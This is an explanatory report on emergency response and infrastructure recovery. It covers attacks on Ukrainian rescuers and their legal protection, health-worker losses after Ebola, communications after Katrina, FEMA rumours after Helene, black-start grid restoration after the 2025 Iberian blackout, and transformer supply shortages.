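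The same precautions slow the work. A responder who used to carry about 10 kg of equipment may now carry 30 kg, and tires sooner. When a warning comes, everyone stops and takes shelter, even if someone is under the rubble or the fire is spreading. After the Kakhovka dam was destroyed in 2023, rescuers had to move a man with a spinal injury out of a flooded district under fire. The journey took almost eight hours, but his painkillers lasted only two. A journalist also told the researchers that rescuers in one case could not check a collapsed building for five days.

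Delays slow each rescue and reduce the number of calls a crew can answer. If a call takes an hour, a team working around the clock can handle 24 a day. Spending an extra half hour in shelter on each call cuts that to 16. Even if no crew members are hurt, this reduces capacity as much as losing one team in three.

Pausing can still save lives overall, because firefighters who are killed cannot respond to later calls. How long crews should wait depends on how likely another attack is and how long the people inside can survive without help. Hrytsei and colleagues believe the pauses have probably led to avoidable deaths, but they did not measure the delays or estimate how many people died because of them.

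Some measures make the choice less painful. Robots can fight certain fires while people stay back, and armoured vehicles let crews keep moving through dangerous areas. Better warnings also help, because a crew that trusts them can keep working until it has to leave. Volunteer firefighters often have no direct line to the military and learn of a threat only after they arrive, when State Emergency Service staff tell them. Hrytsei and colleagues therefore consider close coordination between the military, the service and volunteers one of the best protections.

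### Who took over in Ukraine

Losing a fire station can hurt a town for longer than losing a fire engine. Ukraine can buy or repair a vehicle somewhere safe, but crews near the front mostly patch their stations' roofs and windows themselves, because another attack could undo a full repair. Some crews have had to leave, so the townspeople depend on a station further away for help with kitchen fires as well as attacks.

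Local and volunteer units have filled part of the gap. Ukraine had 876 state fire units in December 2022. By the end of October 2025, it also had 1,034 local units with paid firefighters and 1,177 volunteer units. In Kherson region, local and volunteer units put out 610 fires in 2024, about a quarter of the total. Their number grew over years of war, and many were already working when attacks on rescuers peaked.

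There are too few of these substitutes, however. Ukrainian rules call for enough stations to get a crew to any emergency within 10 minutes in a town and 20 minutes outside it. An official estimated that the country would need another 1,307 local and volunteer units to meet that standard, which it missed even in peacetime. Many of the recruits are also old for the work, because younger men often lack an exemption from military service. One local official in Kharkiv region, who had lost two employees to heart conditions, said, "We take whoever shows up, because there's no other choice."

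Emergency workers' workload has grown at the same time. Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the United Nations in Ukraine. People who lose power and heating accidentally start fires when they improvise with stoves and boilers.

Hrytsei and colleagues recommend exempting more local and volunteer firefighters from conscription and giving injured responders jobs as trainers, analysts or managers, so the service keeps their experience. They also ask donors to prefer vehicles that mechanics can repair quickly inside Ukraine. These measures maintain or increase the number of available crews, whereas armour mainly protects the crews that remain.

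### What the law of war protects

Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that protects rescue workers in wars between states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes these rules, explains in *Civil Defence in International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that the treaty defines civil defence by the task rather than by the organisation that does it. The treaty lists 15 tasks, including warning, evacuation, rescue, firefighting and first aid.

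The list also includes emergency repairs to essential utilities, and Russian strikes have killed energy repair workers as well. The protection covers state civil defence organisations and civilians whom the state calls on to help, as long as they are doing only these tasks. A passer-by who pulls someone from the rubble may not qualify as civil defence, but the treaty still protects them from attack as a civilian.

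An army may stop civil defence workers from doing their job in a case of "imperative military necessity", but the workers do not become lawful targets. They lose their protection only if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their proper tasks. Taking directions from soldiers and carrying a light weapon for self-defence do not count as such acts. Hrytsei and colleagues point out that even after a harmful act, the other side must first warn the workers and, where appropriate, give them time to comply.

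Medical workers have additional protection under the Geneva Conventions. Just Security's 2024 article *Death Toll Climbs in Ukraine With Russia's 'Double-Tap' Strikes* notes that a double-tap strike can break these rules as well as the general ban on attacking civilians. Rescuers who come to put out the fire are still civilians even if the first strike hit a lawful military target, and an attacker who strikes the site again for a reason other than harming them must still weigh the harm to them.

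The treaty's sign for civil defence is a blue triangle on an orange background. It can prevent mistaken attacks, but it cannot stop an attacker who means to break the law. After a deliberate attack, the sign may help a prosecutor, who has to prove that the attackers knew whom they were hitting. Hrytsei and colleagues also collected 169 posts about Ukrainian rescuers, some of them open threats, from 26 pro-Russian Telegram channels. They accept that the posts do not prove who ordered any particular strike.

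Punishment has been rare. A Syrian human rights group identified 58 double-tap attacks by Syrian and Russian forces between 2013 and 2021, and as of 2024 nobody had held Russia to account for its violations in Syria, according to Just Security. The article also found no official body that publicly tracked such attacks in Ukraine. It recommended that governments set up systematic records and that responders wear body cameras, which might help to convict someone years later but would not replace the firefighters a town had lost.

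### Health workers lost to Ebola

Disease can remove trained people just as an attack can. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone killed health workers at a far higher rate than the general population, because they were treating the sick. Many people who never caught Ebola also needed those workers afterwards.

Evans, Goldstein and Popova (2015), in *Health-Care Worker Mortality and the Legacy of the Ebola Epidemic*, estimated how health workers' deaths from Ebola might affect mothers and young children. Liberia had lost about 8% of its doctors, nurses and midwives, Sierra Leone about 7% and Guinea about 1.5%. In a blog post about the paper, the World Bank put the resulting rise in maternal deaths at 111% in Liberia, 74% in Sierra Leone and 38% in Guinea.

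Together these rises would mean 4,022 more women dying each year, according to the World Bank (2015), and would return the three countries to death rates that they had last seen 15 to 20 years earlier. The model also gave about 7,000 more deaths a year among infants and 14,000 among children under five. (Infants are also under five, so these two figures overlap.)

These death figures are estimates from a model that combines the number of health workers lost with other data, and the modelers wanted only the order of magnitude. Caution seems wise, since by this estimate the loss of one health worker in twelve more than doubled maternal deaths in Liberia. It is much easier to believe that the loss raised deaths than that it raised them by this much, though one reason for such a large effect is that the country had very few health workers to begin with.

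Many of the foreign medical teams that came during the epidemic were there to treat Ebola and later went home. Replacing local staff takes years of training. AFP's *World Bank warns of rising maternal deaths post-Ebola* (2015) reported that the three countries needed 43,565 doctors, nurses and midwives for adequate care. The World Bank's director of health called for urgent investment, with training as the priority.

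Recruitment may also become harder when it matters most, and a count of the dead would not include the workers lost this way. The World Bank's *The Ebola epidemic may be over soon but the emergency won't be* warns that young people may decide nursing is too dangerous, and that more doctors may look for jobs abroad.

### Lost communications in Hurricane Katrina

Trained crews are of little use if nobody can tell them where to go. Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, broke the first two steps of the chain across a wide area. An independent panel appointed by the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, reported in 2006 that the storm had knocked out more than 3 million telephone lines, 38 emergency call centres and up to 2,000 mobile phone sites.

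Much of the equipment survived the wind and rain but failed afterwards. Some of it flooded, and elsewhere generators ran out of fuel. Many backup lines failed along with the main ones, which is a common-cause failure. Repair crews then struggled to reach the damage, partly because police and soldiers at checkpoints did not always recognise their right to pass. This is another example of recovery coupling, because repairs were delayed by the security system.

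For callers, the worst problem was that many call centres had no arrangement to send calls elsewhere. Even with one, a neighbouring centre could not help much if the same flood had hit it. The panel recommended that call centres arrange a second backup more than 200 miles away. A hurricane can easily disable two centres 20 miles apart, although such a distant backup would seem excessive for an ordinary power cut.

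In the meantime, amateur radio operators passed on messages, and some National Guard commanders in Mississippi sent theirs by runner. Satellite phones were less vulnerable to the flooding than ordinary ones, but some officials had not charged theirs or did not know how to use them. Even with working radios, different agencies could not always reach each other because their radios were incompatible.

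These substitutes appeared within hours or days, but they carried far fewer messages than the networks they replaced. Phone companies restored the networks themselves fairly quickly, though too late to help people stranded on roofs on the first night. By the panel's account, about 80% of mobile phone sites were working within a week, and nearly 90% of the landline customers who had lost service had it back within ten days.

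Besides distant backups, the panel recommended stores of spare communications equipment, better preparation for long power cuts, and passes to let repair crews through checkpoints. The passes were probably the cheapest of these and could have helped with every repair.

The shortage of reliable reports from New Orleans also allowed exaggerated stories of violence to spread, and officials repeated some of them. Truck and bus drivers refused to use roads that were often safer than they believed, and a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2006 that the stories had delayed relief by frightening these drivers away.

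### Public trust and the rumours after Hurricane Helene

Every step of an emergency response also relies on people's cooperation. They have to call for help, believe warnings, open the door to strangers and agree to leave. Hrytsei and colleagues cite a November 2025 survey in which 86% of people in Ukraine trusted the State Emergency Service. Even so, some civilians near the front refused to evacuate in unarmoured vehicles because they feared an attack on the way. When rescuers could not come, people sometimes blamed their own government before they blamed Russia.

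Trust was weaker in parts of the United States when Hurricane Helene flooded western North Carolina in late September 2024. False claims about the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) spread quickly online, and some national politicians repeated them. One claim was that FEMA would give each survivor only $750. The $750 was a first payment for urgent needs such as food, and survivors could apply for further help. Other claims were that FEMA was seizing damaged homes or had spent its disaster money on migrants.

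Such claims can do harm even if no one stops a truck. FEMA usually pays individual survivors only after they apply, and often after an inspector has seen the damage. A family who believe they will lose their land if they apply may not apply. It is hard to say how many families this affected, because people also do not apply if they have no telephone, do not know about the help or do not need it.

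Threats against staff had a more visible effect. On 12 October FEMA paused some of its door-to-door work after a warning that truckloads of armed militia were hunting its employees. The sheriff's office in Rutherford County found no militia, but arrested one man with a rifle and a handgun and concluded that he had acted alone. The warning was therefore also largely a rumour, although a real armed man was behind it. FEMA could not have known this at first, and sending its staff out anyway would have been reckless.

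As in Ukraine, protecting the workers slowed their work, though the pause was far shorter. FEMA staff moved to fixed sites for a few days before they resumed visiting homes. Survivors could apply by telephone or online, but the storm had cut off phone and internet service in many places. The people who most needed a visit were often unable to travel to a fixed site.

Volunteers started before much of the federal effort. Within days, churches and private pilots were bringing in food, and some groups used mules where the roads were gone. Volunteers filled in well for missing deliveries, but they could not approve federal grants. Recovery capacity therefore includes the authority to make such decisions, as well as people and parts.

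FEMA responded with a web page that corrected common rumours. That probably helped people who already trusted FEMA more than people who did not. Chuck Edwards, the Republican congressman for much of the flooded area, published his own list of corrections in early October and may have been better placed to reach the doubters. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials to be first, right and credible in an emergency. A local politician from the party that most distrusted FEMA had an advantage in credibility.

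Good communication can't make up for bad conduct. After Hurricane Milton, which struck two weeks after Helene, a FEMA supervisor told her team in Florida to avoid homes with signs supporting Donald Trump. The team skipped about 20 homes, and FEMA dismissed her in November 2024. That was a tiny share of FEMA's visits, but it gave people who already suspected the agency of political bias a true story to repeat. The skipped households also had to wait until FEMA sent someone else.

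## Restarting a power grid after a blackout

Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, and after a total blackout there may be no working grid nearby to supply it. Engineers then use a black start, which means restarting the grid from the few generators that need no outside electricity. This is unnecessary after most storms, because repair crews can reconnect customers to a nearby grid that still works.

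### Why most power plants need electricity to start

A large power plant uses a lot of electricity itself. A gas turbine works like a jet engine and cannot run until something, usually an electric motor, spins it fast enough to compress air. A coal plant needs electric pumps to feed its boiler, fans to supply air and mills to grind the coal. Both need power for their control computers and for the pumps that oil their bearings. Most large generators also contain an electromagnet and produce no electricity until it is powered.

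A power plant needs electricity to start, and normally takes it from the grid. In a blackout, the plant is like a car with a full tank and a flat battery. A plant that can start without the grid can supply electricity to start a second plant, which can then start a third.

Hydroelectric plants are usually the easiest to start, because water turns the turbine as soon as someone opens the gates, and a battery or small diesel generator can supply the little electricity this takes. Some gas plants keep a diesel generator on site for the same purpose. A plant may also qualify if it can cut itself off from a failing grid and keep running on its own output. That is part of the definition in FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023). (FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.)

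### From one generator to a whole grid

Operators begin with a plant that can start without outside power and send its electricity along a line to a larger plant that cannot. The two plants and some nearby customers form an island, a small area with its own supply and no connection to anything else. Operators then alternate between adding plants and adding customers. Teams elsewhere build their own islands, and operators eventually connect them.

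Grid operators need to reconnect some customers early, even though supply is scarce, because many plants cannot run steadily below a minimum output and long lines carrying little power push the voltage up.

The difficult part is keeping supply equal to demand. If customers draw more than the generators produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. The frequency of the supply (50 cycles a second, or 50 Hz, in Europe) then falls at an initial rate of

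d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the shortfall, *S* the capacity of the running generators, and *H* the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output.

Suppose operators connect a neighbourhood that uses 10 MW to an island with 100 MW of generators and an *H* of 4 seconds. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 100), or about 0.6 Hz a second. Unless the generators raise their output within a second or two, automatic equipment will start to disconnect customers or plants. On a 25,000 MW grid, connecting the same neighbourhood would make the frequency fall 250 times more slowly, too slowly for anyone to notice.

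Operators reconnect customers in small blocks at first and in larger ones as the re-energized part of the grid grows. They also have to allow for a surge in demand when they reconnect a neighbourhood, because its refrigerators and heaters have been off for hours and many switch on together.

Before joining two islands, operators match their voltage and frequency and wait until the two supplies rise and fall in step. A careless connection can damage machines or bring down both islands. Operators also have to agree which plant will hold the frequency steady afterwards. A larger island is less sensitive to mistakes, so a black start tends to start slowly and speed up, unlike the steady repairs in the pump example.

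Restarting a grid requires a lot of communication. A control-room operator decides which line or neighbourhood to reconnect next, staff at the power plant prepare for the extra load, and the local network company makes the connection. If they cannot reach one another, the work slows or stops. The plants also need enough fuel to run until deliveries resume.

If a neighbouring grid is still working, operators can take electricity from it and skip the hardest steps. Engineers call this top-down restoration, as opposed to bottom-up restoration, which starts from a plant's own battery or diesel generator.

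### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal used both methods after their mainland grids collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, cutting off more than 50 million people. Voltages in Spain had risen too high, so generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage up further. It was the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E to investigate the blackout published its final report in March 2026.

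The times below come mostly from the Spanish government's own inquiry of June 2025.

| Time | Event | Time since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | Electricity from France reaches Spain | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Electricity from Morocco reaches Spain | 31 minutes |
| 15:14 | The first fuel-burning or nuclear unit in Spain reconnects | 2 h 41 min |
| 17:49 to 19:53 | Operators join Spain's main islands | 5 to 7 hours |
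| 18:36 | Spain sends electricity to Portugal | 6 hours |
| 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand has supply | 10 hours |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored | 11 h 49 min |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored | 15 h 27 min |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand has supply | 18 h 27 min |

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report, says the outage lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. Those figures match how long the high-voltage grids took to be fully restored. Some customers waited longer, because even after a transmission line is live, a household has no power until the local company reconnects its street. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, reports that every transmission substation had power by 04:00, but 99.95% of demand was not restored until 07:00.

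Spain's grid restarted slowly at first. The first customers to be reconnected, at 13:07, used 31 MW, about 1/800 of the demand Spain had lost. One fuel-burning or nuclear unit was running at 15:14, 13 were running by 21:20, and 31 were running by shortly after 03:00 the next day.

The recovery was still fast for two whole countries. Much of the equipment had switched off automatically before it could break, so operators could restart the grid without first replacing transformers, which can take far longer.

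### What helped, and which attempts failed

Spain's plan divided the country into seven zones and relied on hydroelectric plants that could start without power from the grid, along with the links to France and Morocco. Much of the early restoration came through those links. The restart grew mainly from three electrical islands, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south, all of which had help from abroad. ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025), a statement issued on the day of the blackout, credited both the hydroelectric plants and the links.

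The supply from Morocco cut out after an hour and a half, and operators had to restart the southern island. Portugal had no outside electricity until 18:36, so it had to build its first islands using its own power plants.

Several of Spain's bottom-up restart attempts failed. Power Magazine lists failures in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the eastern Levante region, Toledo and Andalusia, and reports that operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. But the government's inquiry describes working islands in Galicia and in Asturias and Cantabria that later joined the others, so an area could apparently have both a failed attempt and a working island. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30 despite unsuccessful first attempts.

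Without help from France and Morocco, Spain would probably still have restarted, but more slowly. The episode is therefore more encouraging about countries with working neighbours than about black-start plants. A neighbour can help only if it still has electricity, and France did because it had lost supply only briefly in a small area near the border. A cold spell or a war that affected both countries might leave neither with electricity to spare.

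### What the European inquiry recommended

The panel found failures in telephone systems as well as black-start units. The transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of local network companies and power plants failed, so the operators often could not reach them. The panel recommended that grid operators and important plants have voice and data links that do not use the public telephone network and can run for at least 24 hours. That is over eight hours longer than it took to restore Spain's transmission grid.

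The local companies also had trouble with remote control. When it fails, someone may have to travel to a site to operate a switch by hand. The CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, wrote in 2026 that new rules for black-start plants would not solve this, and that network companies must make sure they can control their equipment through a long power cut.

Solar panels caused a different problem. If operators reconnect an area with many solar panels, these may start feeding in power that the operators can neither see nor control. A large grid would absorb this power, but a small island can collapse. The expert panel asked for clear rules on when to reconnect such areas. Until then, operators can build their islands in areas with less solar power.

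The panel also wanted realistic black-start tests at least every three years, including tests of a plant's ability to run an island. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that plants should repeat the test after significant changes to their voltage controls or protective equipment. A 2017 European regulation already required regular tests of restoration equipment and a review of each restoration plan at least every five years, according to the CNMC. Some units failed anyway, which suggests that the tests were too easy or too rare, or that some plants had not done them.

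Spain has since begun to tighten its rules. According to the CNMC, a procedure to pay plants for black-start service and test them periodically was still awaiting approval in 2026, and the government had ordered a special inspection of everyone who takes part in a restart.

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that many were in place or under way in Spain, without listing which, and promised to study the rest. Its statement is mostly a defence of the company's conduct before the blackout. The inspection results would be better evidence of what has been done.

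### Texas in February 2021

Texas avoided a total blackout in February 2021, but many of the units it would have needed for a black start were failing. Winter Storm Uri had frozen power plants and gas equipment across the state while people were using more electricity to keep warm. The grid operator ordered power companies to cut off millions of customers so that the remaining plants could supply everyone else. It later estimated that the grid had been less than five minutes from collapse.

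If the Texas grid had collapsed, the operator would have had to restart it in the same cold that had disabled those units. Texas has only limited links to neighbouring grids, so it could not have counted on the kind of help Spain received. In their official inquiry, published in November 2021, FERC and NERC recommended a separate study of the problem, which became their 2023 report on Texas.

That study gathered information from nine organisations in the electricity and gas industries. It found that the grid operator had a clear process for hiring black-start units and had used simulations to check that it had enough. However, the operator relied heavily on natural gas, both for these units and for the plants they would start next. Simulations can show that there are enough units if they run, but the bigger risk in a severe freeze is that they won't run.

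Plants that depend on the same fuel can all fail from the same cause, as when a cold spell freezes the wells that supply gas plants a hundred miles apart. Adding a hydroelectric plant, a battery or a plant with its own oil tank reduces this risk more than adding another gas plant.

Some of the compressors that push gas through pipelines run on electricity, so a blackout can cut off the gas that a power plant needs to help restart the grid. FERC and NERC recommended that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart plan identifying the gas equipment that needs electricity first. They also recommended using stored gas, considering batteries and links to other grids, and giving black-start units a higher priority when gas is short.

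### Winter Storm Elliott

The problem also occurred outside Texas in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott struck the grid that covers the eastern half of the United States. At the worst moment, 18% of that grid's expected generating capacity was unavailable, and power companies cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand to keep the rest of the grid running.

According to the official count cited in NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), 155 designated black-start units with a combined capacity of about 19,000 MW stopped, ran at reduced output or failed to start during the six days of the storm. Of these, 119 (77%) burned gas.

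These numbers are alarming, but they are not a failure rate, because NERC's study does not state the total number of designated units. A unit that ran at reduced output might still have been able to start its neighbours, and the 155 units were not necessarily out of action at the same time. The 77% figure is not proof that gas units fail more often than others, since gas units may also make up most of the fleet.

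The count may understate the danger because the grid was still running during the storm. Many plants use electric heating to keep their pipes and instruments from freezing, and a blackout may cut power to it. NERC found that restoration plans had no clear criteria for how long a unit could stand idle in freezing weather before it needed extra protection. The current cold-weather standard for power plants does not specifically address this loss of power either. NERC therefore recommended that owners identify the parts a unit needs for a cold black start, including any it uses only for such a start, and add cold-weather steps to the starting procedure.

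### Fuel for the first hours

Much of the 2025 study is about whether black-start units would have fuel. Of the 79 organisations that answered the question, 42% had no firm contract for gas supply or transport. A plant without one is a lower-priority customer and may get nothing when gas is short.

Several companies expected gas to be available anyway in the early stages of a restart, but NERC found no analysis to support this general assumption. Their argument is reasonable, because a blackout also stops many customers from using gas, which leaves more in the pipes. Some pipelines can also keep running. One gas company reported that 97% of the compressor stations on its main lines burned gas and had backup power, though other companies have stations that need the grid. NERC recommended that the gas and electricity industries work out together what a wide blackout would do to the gas supply.

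A second fuel can guard against a loss of gas, and about half the units in the survey could use one, but only a few had tested whether they could start on it. At least one unit had to start on gas before switching, so its second fuel would be useless for a black start if the gas had already failed. A full test with the gas turned off would reveal this, which is why both American studies recommended testing whether units can start on their second fuel.

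The amount of backup fuel also varied. Only three of the 11 regional grid coordinators required a minimum, which was enough to run for 12 to 16 hours. Spain needed more than 15 hours to restore its transmission grid, in mild weather and with help from its neighbours. Most of the other coordinators asked plants how much fuel they had but didn't set a minimum.

Refilling the tanks would depend on telephones and roads. For most units, operators contacted their fuel suppliers by landline, email or web chat, and operators reported a satellite link to the main supplier for only one unit. Most companies had not looked into how a blackout would affect their backup supplier. NERC recommended that they check both their main and backup means of communication. Some companies already used several suppliers or ordered extra oil when bad weather was forecast.

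An oil-burning plant may also need a waiver to exceed its pollution limits, and the regulator who grants it may have lost power too. Two of the regional coordinators had arranged a procedure with regulators in advance, which costs much less than adding a generator, and NERC urged others to make sure that theirs would work in a blackout.

### What has improved

All the regional coordinators in the 2025 survey had reviewed the Texas study, and some had changed their tests, plans or requirements as a result. New standards had also led power plants to prepare better for cold weather, and some coordinators now required black-start units to have an assured supply of fuel.

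Progress was uneven, though. NERC repeated all three of the Texas study's main recommendations and added nine more. It again found that gas companies' rules and practices gave them no flexibility to prioritize black-start units during a restart. The later study also relied on selected companies' own reports and did not attempt a full risk analysis. It is good evidence of what those companies had prepared for, but it does not show how likely a black start would be to succeed in a severe freeze.

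The mix of black-start plants is also changing. A state-owned power company in New York plans to retire small gas plants, some of which can help restart the grid. It expects other sources to take over that role, including a line that brings in power from elsewhere. NERC notes that such a line might deliver little power if the same cold spell struck the other end, but that it would make the restart less dependent on any one source.

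In both American grids surveyed, restoration plans generally left out power from neighbouring systems. Several companies said they would consider using it at the time, depending on how far the blackout had spread. After the Iberian restart, using this power seems worth rehearsing, as long as the plan still works when the neighbouring systems are also blacked out.

### The people who know how to do it

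It is hard to find out how many people could carry out a black start. NERC's study examines their training in some detail but does not count them. The skills are spread among control-room operators, power plant staff and substation operators, and a shortage in any of these groups could slow a restart.

Very few grid operators have restarted a grid after a real blackout. Blackouts on the scale of the Iberian one are so rare in Europe that an operator could work for 20 years without seeing one. Operators therefore have to get nearly all their skill from practice.

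Most black-start plants in NERC's survey trained their staff in black starts once a year, and a few did so twice. Most of the organisations that would direct a restart used simulators, which let operators rebuild a model grid and see an island collapse if they add too many customers at once. Some companies had no simulator training of their own and joined the regional coordinator's sessions.

NERC found no sign that the simulations included extreme cold. Companies generally taught cold-weather work and black starts as separate subjects. One company said the cold should make no difference because its frost protection would already be in place. Insulation would still work after the grid failed, but electric heaters might not. NERC recommended adding extreme cold to the simulator exercises.

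Substation staff need practice partly because the batteries that power a substation's controls during a blackout last a limited time, about eight hours for most of those in the survey. Some companies had portable generators or battery trailers to extend this, and one reported that its regional coordinator required backup generators at every substation in the restart plan. NERC did not recommend a particular number of hours, but concluded that training staff on the local plan would make a restart more efficient.

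Training each company separately is also not enough, because a restart depends on several of them working together. The European panel recommended joint exercises at least every three years for transmission operators, local network companies and important grid users. They would practise deciding who controls the frequency, how fast to reconnect customers and how to join islands, because misunderstandings about these can cause severe delays.

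People also learn from live tests. The Texas study found that organisations that did extra tests and training used what they learned to improve their plans. Since then, some American coordinators have begun inviting control-room operators to watch black-start tests at power plants. An operator who has watched a unit start has a better idea of how long to wait before using it to supply a town.

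## Spare parts and repair crews

Spain and Portugal restarted their grids within a day partly because most of the equipment had switched off before it could break. When a storm or an attack destroys equipment, crews have to repair or replace it first, and some parts take years to arrive.

### From damage survey to restored supply

Large power transformers are heavy, usually custom-built machines that change voltage on the transmission grid. Suppose one burns out. Engineers survey the damage and decide it is beyond repair. The power company finds a spare or orders a new transformer, and a haulage firm brings it to the site. Meanwhile, another crew clears the wreckage and repairs the foundations. Installers then fit the parts that travelled separately, fill the transformer with insulating oil and test it.

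The example below compares a company that has to order a new transformer with one that has a spare in storage. The 128-week figure is a real average from mid-2025, and the other times are illustrative.

| Step | New order | Stored spare |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 week | 1 week |
| Manufacture | 128 weeks | none |
| Transport | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Site work, during manufacture and transport | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
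| Installation and testing | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 136 weeks | 11 weeks |

Site work overlaps with the wait for the transformer, so only the longer of the two affects the total time. If the company that ordered a new transformer halves its site work from six weeks to three, it saves no time, because manufacture takes longer. The company with a spare would finish three weeks sooner by making the same cut.

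Customers do not necessarily lose power for all this time. According to GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), an audit of American transformer reserves, some power companies can send electricity around a damaged substation or borrow a transformer from a less important one. Others keep a spare already connected. A long blackout is likely only when a company loses more transformers than these measures can cover.

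### Why large power transformers are hard to replace

Manufacturers build most large transformers for a specific site, to match the voltages on both sides and the amount of power that will flow through them. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026), a presentation for the US Department of Energy, gives an average of about 1.3 machines per design, which means most designs are built only once. A neighbouring company's spare may not fit.

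A spare that fits can still be hard to deliver. The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons, and the bridges and rail sidings along the route must be able to carry them. One company told GAO that it paid over $400,000 to move a transformer about 275 miles by road. Another showed GAO a special trailer that cost over $1 million. Such vehicles are not readily available, so companies need to plan routes and transport before a transformer fails.

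Spares are also expensive, at up to $10 million each. Some companies told GAO that they could not afford one, and others feared that regulators would not let them charge customers for it. A single fire or flood can destroy both the working machine and a spare stored beside it. Storing the spare elsewhere avoids this risk but adds transport time to the repair.

A much smaller missing part can also delay repairs, such as a bushing, the insulated fitting that lets a power line connect safely to the transformer. In *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, Patel (2026) reports two-year waits for bushings. Some of the companies in GAO's study keep spare bushings, which are far easier to store than a whole transformer.

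### How long orders take

American buyers waited about 50 weeks for a transformer in 2021, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. Waits have grown since then, but estimates differ. The table draws on these sources:

- NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president
- IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), based on the International Energy Agency's survey of leading companies
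- POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, which quotes a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie
- S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), an interview with the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker
- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, from another consultancy

| Source | Date of estimate | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| NIAC | 2024 | 2 to 4 years |
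| IEA | 2025 | Up to 4 years for large power transformers |
| POWER Magazine | Mid-2025 | Average of 128 weeks, or 144 for those that connect power plants |
| S&P Global | January 2026 | Up to 40 months |
| Rystad Energy | Undated | Over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest |

Some of these figures are averages and others are maximums, so an average of two and a half years is compatible with a maximum of four. They also cover machines of different sizes. *Material and Equipment Unavailability*, by the regional reliability body MRO, gives the highest figure, a wait of over five years for large substation transformers in 2024, up from one or two before 2020.

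All these figures are for ordinary orders. Replacements could come sooner after a disaster, because a manufacturer might move a company with a blackout to the front of the queue. That would help less if many companies needed replacements at once.

### Competition from data centres and new power plants

Demand for power transformers in the United States has risen 119% since 2019, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER Magazine. Demand for the transformers that connect power plants to the grid rose 274%, nearly quadrupling, though Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) says it nearly tripled over about the same period. Either way, a company replacing a damaged transformer competes with many companies that are building something new.

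Data centres are a large part of this competition. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) reports a forecast that their spending on electrical equipment will rise from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030. But *Making the connection* (American Clean Power, 2025) also lists new factories, electric cars, heat pumps and the replacement of old equipment among the causes of demand.

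The most detailed forecast is Yao and Dvorkin's *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026). They estimated how much equipment the United States would need by 2030, including replacements for worn-out machines, and compared the copper, steel and other materials required with the likely supply. They project that if electricity demand grows fast, the country will be about 28.5% short of the equipment it needs. This total includes solar inverters and car chargers as well as transformers.

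The shortfall in transformers alone is almost 15%, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. A severe trade disruption would raise it to about 25%, but there would be enough transformers if demand grows only modestly. Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the overall equipment shortfall. They also use more copper, the scarcest material. Their transformers contain about four times as much of it as conventional ones of the same capacity, according to Yao and Dvorkin.

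Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for supply because manufacturers rarely publish what their factories can produce. Their forecast of the shortfall in 2030 could be too low if factories lack skilled workers, or too high if manufacturers can outbid other users of copper. The exact figure is therefore less certain than the finding that demand from data centres could matter a great deal.

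Dvorkin told Newsweek that power companies must outbid other buyers, some of which can pay extra for speed (Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). He added that parts and maintenance for existing transformers also cost more in a tight market, and that transformers fail more often when companies keep them in service too long. A shortage can therefore cause more breakdowns and also delay repairs.

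### Whether poor purchasing is to blame

Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage within 12 to 14 months, and that other suppliers could do the same. He thinks power companies wait longer because they buy from a short list of familiar manufacturers, and because their purchasing rules keep other suppliers from reaching the people who could approve a different choice.

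Tarver has a financial interest in saying this, since he charges 12% to 15% on top of the factory price. His 12 to 14 months also start only once the buyer has approved the engineering drawings, so they are not directly comparable with a wait that starts from the order. Some purchasing rules also have good reasons, because companies need to check safety, cybersecurity and quality. One company that had turned to newer foreign manufacturers told GAO that the quality was less consistent.

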